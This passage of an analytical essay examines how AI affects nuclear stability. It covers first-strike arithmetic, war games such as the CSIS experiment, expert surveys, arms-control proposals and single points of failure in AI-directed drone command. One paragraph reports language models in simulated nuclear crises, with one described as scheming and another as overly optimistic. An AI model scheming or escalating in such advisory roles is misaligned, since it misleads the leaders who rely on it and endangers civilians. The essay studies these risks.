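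The table also gives the strike threshold, assuming that a strike is worth 0.9 if it succeeds completely and 0 if there is any retaliation, and that being struck first (S) is worth 0.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 5% | 3 | 96% |
| 99% | 37% | 1 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 | 19% |
| 99% for 80 launchers, 80% for 20 | 0.5% | 4.8 | 99.5% |

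In the last row, the attacker understands 80 of the launchers well but knows less about the other 20, perhaps because they are a new model or use new decoys. The chance of complete success is 0.99⁸⁰ × 0.80²⁰, or about 0.5%. Even if the attacker were certain to destroy all 80 familiar launchers, the chance would rise only to 1.2%. A mixture of old and new equipment can therefore protect a nuclear force if the attacker cannot defeat both by the same method.

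*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much an attacker must hope to gain. If π is the chance of complete success, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attack, the gain must exceed

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Ignoring I, the required gain is 1.7 times the damage when π is 37%, 20 times when it is 5%, and about 190 times when it is 0.5%. The formula leaves out the fear of being attacked, which can make a bad gamble look better than waiting.

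These figures also show why Pimpale regards missile defence as essential to the plan. Suppose each launcher has one missile, the first strike destroys 99% of launchers and the defence stops 90% of the remaining missiles. On average, one in 1,000 of the original missiles then gets through, and the attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation rises from 37% to 90%. Kent and Thaler worried about this effect in 1990. But it depends on few warheads surviving. A single submarine can carry as many as 200, and even a defence with a 99.9% chance of stopping each one would have an 18% chance of missing at least one.

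### When the failures are not independent

A common-cause failure can make the real odds very different from those in the table. On the defender's side, for example, the 100 launchers might all receive orders through the same software, and a cyberattack on it might leave them in their garages. If the cyberattack has a 30% chance of working, and success would raise the chance of destroying each launcher from 97% to 99.9%, the attacker's overall chance of destroying all 100 rises from 5% to about 30%. A calculation that used the average kill rate across both cases, 97.9%, and treated the outcomes as independent would give a 12% chance and hide much of the danger.

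The attacker can suffer a common-cause failure too. Suppose that it uses one recognition model to find all 100 launchers and expects a 99% chance of destroying each one. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the defender has found a camouflage pattern the model cannot recognise, in which case the attack destroys only half the launchers. The chance of destroying every launcher falls only from 37% to 33%, but the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of facing about 50 surviving launchers. That result would be practically impossible if the outcome for each launcher were independent.

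Peacetime tests would be unlikely to reveal either failure. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker cannot try its malware on the real command network because the test might look like the start of an attack. The attacker has to use a model of the network, which may omit a backup that would defeat the malware. The defender can reduce the danger by running separate networks on different software and keeping some equipment that is not digital. Old command systems may be harder to maintain, but replacing all of them with one modern system could give an attacker a single point to attack.

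### Confidence in retaliation and risks with AI

The chance that launchers survive also affects how a government uses AI. Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more a state trusts its second-strike capability, the fewer risks it will take with AI in its nuclear forces. If a government expects its submarines to survive, it gains little from a fast but unreliable warning system. It has more reason to automate its response if it fears losing everything in the first half-hour.

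Horowitz thinks this may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. He expects vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, or even Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. Russia has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. The United States, by contrast, decided to keep a crew in its new B-21 bomber.

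Russia fits the theory only partly, because it already has silos, submarines and mobile launchers. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies heavily on nuclear weapons because it considers its conventional forces inferior to America's. He also suggests that autocrats may like automation because they distrust their own soldiers. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so their choices cannot show whether vulnerability or distrust matters more. Horowitz says the evidence is still to come.

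If Pimpale is right, the claim that AI makes a disarming strike possible could be dangerous even if it is false. Suppose an attacker's real chance of success is 5% but the defender believes it is 37%. The defender might adopt launch on warning to guard against a strike its rival would never attempt. Pimpale also expects governments to enlarge their arsenals and shorten decision times before anybody completes the satellites and interceptors.

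The hype periods and trust gaps that Horowitz describes could both cause trouble in missile warning. An officer who trusts new software too much might accept a false alarm, while too little trust might lead the officer to ignore a tool that would have exposed the error. Union generals in the American Civil War trusted new technology too little when they preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loaders. Horowitz expects experience to bring a third stage, calibration, when users trust the technology about as much as it deserves. He thinks a little too much doubt might be a useful hedge against automation bias in missile warning.

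Nuclear crews, however, may never reach the third stage. They can learn from missile tests and false alarms how often the software is wrong on ordinary days, but they have no real nuclear attack to learn from. A major update could also send them back to the hype period, because their experience would be with the old version.

### When conventional attacks endanger nuclear weapons

A government can threaten a rival's nuclear forces without intending to, because many systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Examples from the roundtable *Introduction* include warning satellites, communications networks and missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. An attacker might disable a warning satellite to protect its aircraft from conventional missiles. The defender would see only that part of its nuclear warning system had stopped working, as it would expect just before a nuclear attack.

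AI-aided targeting can create the same problem when two kinds of weapon look alike. Suppose a country has 200 similar missile trucks, 40 of them with nuclear warheads, and an opponent's software can find the trucks but cannot distinguish the nuclear ones. If the opponent destroys 50 trucks at random, it will destroy ten nuclear trucks on average, a quarter of the 40. Faster targeting would do this damage sooner and give both governments less time to notice it. A list of trucks to avoid would help only if somebody kept it accurate, and the strike on the school in Minab came after such a record had been neglected for years.

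The defender also has to consider that the damage might be deliberate. The *Introduction* warns that an attacker might use conventional weapons against nuclear forces because it expects the victim to hesitate to respond with nuclear ones. A government that fears this might launch on warning, or allow field commanders to use nuclear weapons without further orders.

A disarming first strike would still rarely be sensible. Suppose that a leader who is losing a conventional war values continued fighting at only 0.3, a nuclear first strike (F) at 0.05 and being struck first (S) at 0. Striking first would then make sense only if the leader thought an enemy first strike was more than 83% likely, down from 95%. Disaster seems more likely to come from retaliation against an attack that is not happening, or from a limited nuclear strike meant to stop the conventional war. Horowitz adds that nuclear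 powers already plan for conventional defeat, so a rapid one would not necessarily surprise them.

Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers that can carry them, and the *Introduction* notes that long-range precision weapons and cyberattacks had not led to nuclear escalation in the war in Ukraine. This gives some reason for optimism, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no need to fear that the drones were the first stage of a nuclear attack. If American drones had hit the same aircraft, Russian commanders would have had to consider at once whether an American nuclear attack was beginning.

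## War games on what leaders do when a rival's AI is unknown

Nuclear powers have not yet fought each other with forces that rely heavily on AI, so there is no record of how leaders behave in such a war. Researchers therefore use war games, in which people play governments or commanders in an invented conflict, to test two predictions. One is that fast autonomous weapons will put pressure on each side to shoot first. The other is that leaders will hold back if they do not fully understand their own or a rival's systems.

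### Machine speed and human doubt

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue for the first prediction. They imagine two swarms of autonomous drones close together during a crisis. If one side waits for a person to assess each sign of attack, the other side's swarm may destroy its drones first. The software therefore has to evade or counter-attack within a fraction of a second. If it mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, the other swarm responds to a real attack, and the two countries may be fighting before anyone has checked the original warning.

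Programs with different owners already interact in ways that neither owner intended. In April 2011, the pricing software of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one seller stepped in. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, computerised trading helped drive down American share prices until automatic circuit breakers suspended it. Two hostile swarms would have no outside authority, like a stock exchange, to stop the fighting. Rival armed forces also cannot rehearse together, so neither can test beforehand how their programs will react to each other.

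Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous swarms to make planned attacks more tempting too. The attacker risks no pilots, the drones can be cheap, and a swarm is hard to stop because it comes from many directions at once. Altmann and Sauer think none of these advantages would change much by itself, but together they increase the benefit of striking first (F). The argument about runaway reactions applies only when both sides have such weapons, because otherwise the software has nothing equally fast to react to. The temptation to attack an enemy without them would presumably remain.

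The opposite prediction starts from the risk, which Altmann and Sauer also mention, that autonomous weapons could destroy friendly forces faster than people could intervene. That risk gives commanders a reason to keep people in control. The captain who postponed a software update off Yemen was cautious in this way. A leader with similar doubts about a whole force would put F lower and need to be surer of an enemy attack before striking. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that any government is unlikely to let machines decide on a nuclear launch, but that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed could make people more likely to start a nuclear war.

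The effect of doubt about a rival's systems is harder to predict, because the unknown software might be worse than it looks or much better. A leader who fears that it is better will expect to fare badly if struck first, and so has more reason to strike first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that worries about a first strike might make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis" even if the worries were unjustified. Caution and haste could also occur in the same crisis, if a president hesitated for days while two swarms at sea reacted in milliseconds.

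### The CSIS experiment

*Algorithmic Stability*, a CSIS paper by Jensen, Atalan and Macias, describes an experiment that the CSIS Futures Lab ran in early 2023 on uncertainty about a rival's AI. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, whose treaty ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability. CSIS invented the countries to reduce the influence of players' opinions about America or China.

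CSIS divided the players at random into two groups and put them in separate rooms. Both groups received the same goals and the same account of the crisis and the military balance. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. The informed group knew how Purple's AI compared with Green's. The uninformed group knew that Purple had AI but not how good it was or how far Purple's decisions depended on it. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated over three rounds, whatever the players did.

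In the first round, Purple was threatening Orange but had not attacked. Each player chose three responses from a list of 24, which had six options each for diplomatic, informational, military and economic action, graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). The two groups did not differ significantly in their mix of options or in average severity, and no player relied on military options alone. But 60% of the uninformed group's choices were at level 3, against 36% of the informed group's. CSIS calls these mid-level choices probing, because players used them to test Purple's abilities and resolve.

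The uninformed players wanted more surveillance to find out whether Purple was using AI that might misread their intentions. They realised Purple might respond by deploying its own forces, but decided the information was worth the risk. They also suggested outside mediation and moving ships and aircraft away from Purple. They were therefore more cautious in some ways and more provocative in others.

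The informed group also increased surveillance but worried less about Purple's software. They reasoned that programs learn from past patterns, in which extra surveillance is common and war is rare, so Purple's AI would probably not conclude that war was coming. This suggests that false alarms are less of a worry on an ordinary day, but in a crisis Purple's officers would have good reason to tell the software to expect an attack, as an officer watching for missiles would.

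In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Twenty got through, killing as many as 20 of Orange's personnel and four Green advisers. In the third round, it attacked much more widely with conventional weapons, hitting Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars, bomber bases and submarine ports, and it threatened to use nuclear weapons.

Players then had to choose which part of Purple's forces to attack. The informed group tended to prefer the systems that process information and support decisions, hoping to slow Purple down and give people time to think. It worried about hitting data centres, which often share sites with power and telecommunications equipment that civilians need. The uninformed group preferred to hit weapons because it did not know how much Purple's decisions depended on software. The difference between the groups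 was not statistically significant.

The groups differed significantly only in the third round. The informed group chose limited strikes that left Purple a way out, while the uninformed group hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons. Its members described this as "escalating to de-escalate", using greater force to make up for what they did not know.

| Choice or judgement | Informed group | Uninformed group | Significant difference? |
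|---|---|---|---|
| Overall strategy, round 1 | Several kinds of pressure | Several kinds of pressure | No |
| Mildest responses (level 1), round 1 | 10 | 4 | Not in severity overall |
| Mid-level responses (level 3), round 1 | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) | Not in severity overall |
| Preferred target | Processing and decision systems | Weapons | No |
| Risk of nuclear escalation, rounds 2 and 3 | Similar | Similar | No |
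| Conventional response, round 3 | Limited strikes | Stronger strikes | Yes |

### How much 29 players can show

The lack of a significant difference in strategy or nuclear risk is weak evidence that there was none. If the groups were about equal in size, each had 14 or 15 people. If 40% of informed leaders and 60% of uninformed ones would choose a risky option, an experiment of this size would detect the difference about one time in five at best. It could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as 25% of one group against 75% of the other.

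The shift to mid-level probing is suggestive but could be chance. The percentages imply about 77 choices in all, although 29 players with three choices each should have made 87. If all 77 were independent, a gap as large as 36% against 60% would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But each player made several choices, and if a player's choices were always alike, the probability would be about 21%. The true probability is probably between 3% and 21%.

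The finding of a stronger conventional response has better support, but CSIS made at least six comparisons. If there were no real effects, six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would have a 26% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. The players also talked to one another before choosing, so one persuasive person could have swayed everyone in a room. Repeating the game with many small teams, each deciding separately, would be much more convincing than adding a few players to each room.

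CSIS draws a broader conclusion than its experiment supports. It treats the similar strategies in round 1 as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory. But both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment compared known AI capabilities with unknown ones and could not show whether AI itself leads to escalation. CSIS acknowledges that later games should include a rival without AI. It also describes the known capabilities as "balanced", which suggests that the informed group knew Purple had no lead. The uninformed players may have hit harder because they feared they were behind. If so, a group that knew it was behind might have hit just as hard.

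Players also never had to decide whether to strike first, because Purple always attacked first, so the game is better evidence about retaliation than about first strikes. The harsher response could even deter an attack if Purple's leaders foresaw it and expected to gain less from going first. But a rival that expected Green to attack its weapons right away would also have a reason to use them early. Both countries in the game had a second-strike capability, which Horowitz thinks matters most. Players whose nuclear forces were vulnerable might have judged the nuclear risk very differently.

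### RAND's game and signals sent through autonomy settings

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND war game in which machines had a more active role. The game explored a conventional conflict in which each side had a different mix of human and machine decision-making. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended, much as Altmann and Sauer had predicted.

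This usefully illustrates their argument but is only modest evidence for it, because the designers of a game decide how its machines behave. The same is true of a second RAND project, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues' *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which adapted a commercial board game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles in fights between company-sized American and enemy units. This required changing the game's rules and its statistics for who hits whom. Such a game can show what would follow if those statistics were right, but it can't test whether they are.

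Wong and colleagues also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because attacking them means killing people. Yet replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment. Both findings could hold if allies feel just as well protected by drones, but enemies think they can shoot one down without starting a war.

Players also changed their autonomy settings to signal resolve. A government that lets its weapons respond without approval tells its rival that an attack will bring retaliation even if its leaders lose their nerve. The threat is believable partly because it is dangerous for the side that makes it. Suppose two fleets stay close together for ten days, with a 2% chance each day of a false sign of attack. Over the ten days, the chance that a false sign leads to firing is about 2% if people catch nine out of ten of them,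 and about 18% if the weapons respond by themselves.

The rival also has to notice the signal. In a simulation that the Long Term Strategy Group ran for the Pentagon in 2014, the Chinese side sent ballistic missile submarines into the Bohai Sea to show its resolve. The American side received no intelligence about the move, so it missed the signal. A system's autonomy setting is even harder to observe than a submarine deployment.

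RAND expects machines to understand human signals less well than people do, especially those meant to calm a crisis. For example, a government might switch its weapons back to requiring human approval as a concession, while the rival's software recorded only that the same number of ships were in the same place.

Doubt about AI may also make a leader cautious without making the leader safer, because a rival can take caution for weakness. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a team playing China faced two versions of the American National Security Council, one run by people and the other by AI. The AI council signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation, and the Chinese team attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. The team backed down against the human council, which had seemed readier to fight. This was a single comparison,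 however, and Americans played the Chinese team. The institute warns of mirror imaging, the habit of assuming that an opponent thinks as one does.

### What experts expect of a first strike

Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, instead asked 25 security experts from several continents to score technologies from 1 to 5 for their effect on strategic stability. Their study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) reports the share of experts who gave each technology a 4 or 5. The table shows three of the five technologies and five of the eight military tasks.

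| Task | Hypersonic missiles | Space systems | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strike on the enemy's weapons | 68% | 62% | 24% |
| Attack without warning | 56% | 47% | 19% |
| Disrupting the enemy's targeting and analysis | 16% | 81% | 66% |
| Deception | 4% | 38% | 52% |
| Delegating launch authority | 0% | 19% | 42% |

The experts considered fast, manoeuvrable missiles a much more worrying first-strike tool than AI, but they rated AI highly for its ability to confuse the other side. This does not contradict Altmann and Sauer, because the survey was about nuclear stability and did not ask what happens when two conventional swarms meet. AI might also have scored higher if it had not been a separate category. For example, Ellison and colleagues describe satellite swarms that use algorithms to track mobile launchers, and an expert could have counted those under space.

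The sample is also small. The percentages for AI fit 21 answers better than 25, so the 24% is probably five people. If three more had given AI a 4, the figure would have been 38%. A survey like this can show which dangers specialists take seriously, but not how large those dangers are.

Ellison and colleagues think that AI's main effect may come from uncertainty about what it can do, whether or not it works well. They report that in private sessions, senior American officials could not name a specific Chinese AI system that made them fear for stability. Secrecy may have stopped some of them from answering. If they really did not know, they were in much the same position as CSIS's uninformed players, who probed more and then hit back harder.

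### Games since 2024

No published game from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the CSIS comparison with more people. The closest design is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which teams of experts advised the American president in an imaginary crisis with China and set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether the weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained. This is a good way to study doubt about one's own forces, which CSIS left out. A leader who trusts the weapon's accuracy but not its crew might choose human approval, while one who doubts the weapon instead might want better software first.

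Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war gaming at the Hoover Institution, has run games on AI and escalation for several years, with players on both sides. One was set in May 2026, which was still in the future when she began. In June 2026, she told Keating in an interview for *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that the game felt "a little bit less like science fiction". Early players had to imagine the software, but recent ones may have used something like it at work, so changes in players' behaviour over the years could reflect experience with AI as well as changes in the scenario.

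Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), on a Taiwan war game from March 2026, suggests that a new weapon may change little. The game tested long-range underwater drones and found them promising for surveillance before a war, mine clearance and swarming attacks in narrow waters. However, they were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait, and the report found them useful but not decisive. Their usefulness also depended on having large numbers, planning ahead and combining them with the rest of the American and allied forces. The game concerned what the drones could do, so it bears more on the value of F than on how a frightened leader would behave.

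Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put models from three companies through simulated nuclear crises and found that Claude managed escalation rather like a skilled human leader, GPT was too optimistic, and Gemini schemed. If governments used such models as advisers, the course of a crisis might depend on which models they chose. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (September 2026), League and Dawson describe a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The researchers do not know why AI players escalate. The cause might lie in the models' training, the instructions or the scenario, and each would need a different remedy.

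These results are relevant to what AI advisers might recommend, but they are poor evidence of how human leaders would react to a rival's AI. *Human vs. Machine* found that experts and language models responded differently even when they faced the same crisis.

### Players and leaders

Nuclear strategists have long had to work without experience of nuclear war. Ellison and colleagues recall RAND strategist Alain Enthoven's reply to a military officer: "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, cites this lack of nuclear wars to study as a reason to run war games. Unlike survey respondents, players have to live with the consequences of their choices, at least until the game ends.

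A player who orders a strike in a war game kills nobody and will not have to explain it to voters, which could make players bolder than real leaders. Players could also be more careful, since colleagues are watching and a reckless move might embarrass them. Without real cases to compare with the games, researchers cannot tell which effect is larger or correct for it.

Players may also be more aggressive because they expect a war game to include a war. In CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, from the same series as the AI experiment, most participants felt drawn to escalate in every scenario, though they did not expect to gain much by it. Random assignment partly addresses this problem, because even if all the players are too aggressive, the difference between the informed and uninformed groups may still show how uncertainty affects their decisions. Random assignment would not help if uncertainty affected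 experts in a game differently from a president in a crisis.

War games are seldom played by the people who would make the real decisions. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* points out that it is hard to get a general or a member of the National Security Council to give up a day for a game, and harder still to recruit Chinese or Russian players with government connections. Games about China therefore often measure what Americans think Chinese leaders would do. That is a serious weakness here, because a wrong guess about what would lead a rival to strike could start a war by mistake.

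CSIS suggests using language models to play the people missing from the games. Models are cheap to run, and researchers could repeat the same crisis hundreds of times, which would solve the problem of small samples. But a model told to act as a Chinese general might reproduce what foreigners have written about Chinese generals, and running more games would not correct that error.

When a war game has few players, the reasons they give can be more useful than counts of their choices. The War on the Rocks article makes this point about games that researchers run only once or twice. In the CSIS experiment, the uninformed players said they used force to compensate for missing intelligence. Twenty-nine people are too few to establish how often leaders would reason this way, but an intelligence service could look for the same argument in a rival's military writing and exercises.

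## Proposals to make mixed forces easier to judge

In the CSIS war game, the players who knew little about their rival's AI wanted both governments to understand each other's systems, expecting this to make the crisis more stable. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar for nuclear weapons by limiting equipment that each could see and count. This method works badly for autonomy because the feature that matters most to a rival may be a software setting.

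### How Cold War treaties made weapons countable

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, limited each superpower to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, and to 2,250 from 1981. The US Senate never ratified it, but its rules show how negotiators dealt with weapons that looked alike. Each side was to check the other's compliance by "national technical means", chiefly satellites.

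An aircraft built like a heavy bomber could stay out of the total if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it could not do a bomber's job. The lack of a bomb bay might qualify, but new paint would not. The Soviet Union agreed that, within six months of the treaty taking effect, it would alter 31 Myasishchev tankers that had the same basic design as one of its bombers. Similarly, unarmed drones had to look different from cruise missiles, and neither side could convert them into cruise missiles with a range above 600 km.

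Satellites could not show which launchers held missiles with several independently aimed warheads, so the negotiators assumed the worst. Once a country had tested a type of launcher with such a missile, every launcher of that type counted as having one. Later treaties added inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured the neutrons their warheads gave off.

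Such rules suited equipment that took a long time to convert and left visible traces of the work. Moscow also had a reason to cooperate, because without the alterations the 31 tankers would have counted toward the ceiling and left room for fewer missiles or bombers. But even nuclear arms control has since weakened, and New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

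### Why the method fails for software

A rival cannot see a drone's autonomy setting from the outside, just as it cannot see a Patriot battery's. A software update could change the setting overnight, and another could reverse the change before an inspection.

Assuming the worst would not solve the problem. If every ship of a type tested in automatic mode counted as autonomous, all Aegis ships would count, including those whose crews approve each shot. A limit on autonomous systems based on that rule would make the US Navy choose between keeping its ships and keeping the automatic mode that protects them from sudden missile attacks. The rule would also miss a drone that had flown only under human control but received autonomous software just before a war.

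Inspectors could examine the software itself. Suppose that 50 of a country's 500 drones carry a forbidden program. Inspectors who check 20 drones at random have about an 88% chance of finding at least one that carries it. A clean result holds only until the next software update, and it shows which program a drone carries, not how that program would behave in battle. Nuclear inspectors can compare a physical measurement with an objective standard, but Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. Researchers can study the inner workings of a neural network, but not yet well enough to give inspectors conclusive evidence.

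*Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, a Help Net Security article about a research paper, describes a possible starting point. Governments would first agree on what to share, such as code, training data, logs and model weights (the numbers a network learns in training), with privacy protections so that no government hands over everything. They could also monitor the computing power each country uses for military AI, because large amounts of computing leave measurable traces. Monitoring might reveal a big new military model, but it would not show whether a cheap drone carries a $300 guidance module.

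There is also no limit on the number of autonomous weapons, so governments lack the Soviet Union's motive for altering its tankers. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, since countries are still working out what they want from the technology. They see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which try to reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what weapons countries own.

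### Promises of human control

The broadest of these measures is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department published in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that sixty countries have endorsed it. The declaration sets out shared norms, so a rival can learn what a government is willing to promise in public. Like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, it gives no information about the setting on a particular ship. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a non-binding text that could lead to international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

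American and Chinese officials discussed military AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. The two governments had more success that November, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of nuclear weapons.

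This promise covers only the last step. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* distinguishes nuclear command and control, the president's exercise of authority over the weapons, from the wider network that also includes communications. A government could keep the authority to launch in human hands and still use AI to select which warnings reach the president. Keating makes a similar objection, using the chatbot's false report of nuclear components on a Chinese-flagged ship. People controlled the boarding operation but acted on an error a machine had introduced earlier.

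A promise to keep humans in control of launches would still be useful if it ruled out a fully automatic "dead hand". But Horowitz thinks the vulnerable nuclear powers, which have the most reason to want a dead hand, may be the least willing to sign.

In Shenzhen in November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi extended the principle to conventional war, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, people must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without them. The broad version might forbid an Aegis ship from firing in automatic mode, unless the captain who switched the mode on counts as involved. The narrow version would allow this, but might also allow two drone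 swarms to start shooting at each other, since neither government would have launched a major operation. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

### Explaining accidents

If governments cannot observe autonomy settings, they can at least try to prevent an accident from becoming a war. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Their official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces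 and a dialogue on AI in November.

Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The older agreement used notifications and shared information to reduce misunderstandings about what ships were and why they were moving. Horowitz thinks it lowered the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". The new agreement would encourage governments to share information about deployed autonomous systems and to notify each other when something went wrong. He expects it to work best in peacetime and accepts that some uncertainty about autonomy would remain.

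Software makes it hard to prove that a attack was an accident. Imagine that one country's drone sinks another's patrol boat, and the second country's leaders think there is a 25% chance that the attack was deliberate. The first country then calls to blame a software fault. If countries make such calls after 90% of accidents but also after 60% of deliberate attacks, the call lowers the leaders' estimate only to 18%. If countries still call after 90% of accidents but after just 10% of deliberate attacks, the estimate falls below 4%.

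The agreement would therefore be more valuable if it deterred false excuses. For example, it could require the owner to ground every drone of the same type for two days, which an attacker would be reluctant to do mid-attack. The owner could also hand over the drone's logs, but those might help the other side defeat the drone. A telephone call would be too slow to stop the first exchange between two swarms, but it might keep the rest of both fleets out of the fight.

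### Describing where AI is used in command

CSIS suggests that arms control should focus more on where and how AI supports decisions in a crisis. For example, a government might explain that software sorts its satellite images but that officers assess every missile warning without it. An opponent could then avoid destroying a system whose loss might look like the start of a nuclear attack or trigger an automatic response. The description would not cover how accurate the software is or how far leaders trust it, and both may change faster than the formal roles assigned to software and officers.

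| Measure | What a rival would learn | What would stay hidden | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Which norms a government accepts | How particular systems work and which settings they use | Sixty endorsements |
| American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons | That both governments promise human control | The use of AI in warning and planning | Agreed in 2024 |
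| American and Chinese incident channel | The owner's explanation | Whether the explanation is true | Agreed in September 2026 |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Which autonomous systems are nearby | Their current autonomy settings | Proposal |
| Exchanges about AI in command | Which decisions AI supports | Its accuracy, and leaders' trust in it | Proposal |

Such a description could also help a rival choose targets. In the CSIS game, players who knew about their rival's AI tended to target its processing and decision systems.

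### Whether to reveal or conceal a capability

*Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, examines this dilemma for secret military capabilities in peacetime. Revealing a capability can influence a rival but also gives it a chance to develop a countermeasure. Green and Long argue that the choice depends on how the rival is likely to respond and on whether the state has other capabilities that could do the same job.

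By this reasoning, armies will often have good reason not to reveal how their AI works. An army can display 500 extra interceptors without making them useless, because the attacker still has to get past them. But if it reveals how its recognition model finds launchers, a rival may be able to hide its launchers with just a new camouflage pattern.

The effect on a crisis also depends on whether the capability is mainly defensive. Evidence of better defences lowers the value a rival puts on striking first (F), which raises its strike threshold. Evidence that the other side could destroy more launchers in a surprise attack lowers the value the rival puts on being struck first (S), which makes it quicker to attack. Keeping this offensive capability secret is also risky, because a rival that knows nothing may imagine something worse. CSIS's uninformed players responded to uncertainty by probing.

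Governments might find it easier to share safety measures. Horowitz compares these to permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon without making it more destructive. The AI equivalent is unclear, because a technique that stops a drone from attacking the wrong vehicle also makes it better at attacking its intended target. American officials worried about China's progress would have reason to hesitate before sharing such a technique.

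### Limiting how much can fail at once

A government can also change its force so that one hidden flaw matters less. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes a protection that armies already have. A general's order passes through many people, who divide it into smaller tasks and can question it if it does not fit what they see, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. A drone wingman has no such independence. If software directed groups of drones, and higher-level software directed that software, a hacker, a coup plotter or a faulty program near the top could take control of most of the force.

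Torges proposes adapting the safeguards that nuclear powers have long used to protect a very destructive force that a few people control. One is to authenticate orders, so that the force obeys only genuine ones. Another is containment, which limits how much of the force any one point in the command network can reach and avoids vulnerabilities common to the whole force. Torges would also require more than one party to approve the use of the force, or let subordinates refuse certain orders. Commanders are likely to resist shared approval or a right of refusal because either would restrict them, but authentication and containment protect their control.

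Limiting how many drones each control post directs makes losing the whole force much less likely, but it does not reduce the average loss. If one post directs 1,000 drones and an enemy has a 2% chance of taking it over, the average loss is 20 drones. Ten posts with 100 drones each have the same average loss if the enemy has an independent 2% chance of taking over each post. The chance of losing at least one group rises to 18%, but the chance of losing all 1,000 drones falls to almost zero. This is a good trade for a country that could survive losing 100 drones but not 1,000.

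The benefit disappears if all ten posts run the same program and the enemy finds a flaw in it. Different programs would help, but buying from different companies may not make them different enough. *AI in government* warns that leading models share basic designs and learn from overlapping internet data, so one flaw could affect models from several laboratories. The competing language models that could replace Claude in the Maven targeting system might therefore protect the Pentagon better against a contract dispute than against enemy deception.

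Variety also creates more connections between systems that have to work together. The table assumes that each program has a 10% chance of a flaw that an enemy can use to disable it, that every pair of programs must exchange data, and that each connection has a 2% chance of a serious fault. In the third column, half of the 10% risk comes from flaws common to all the programs.

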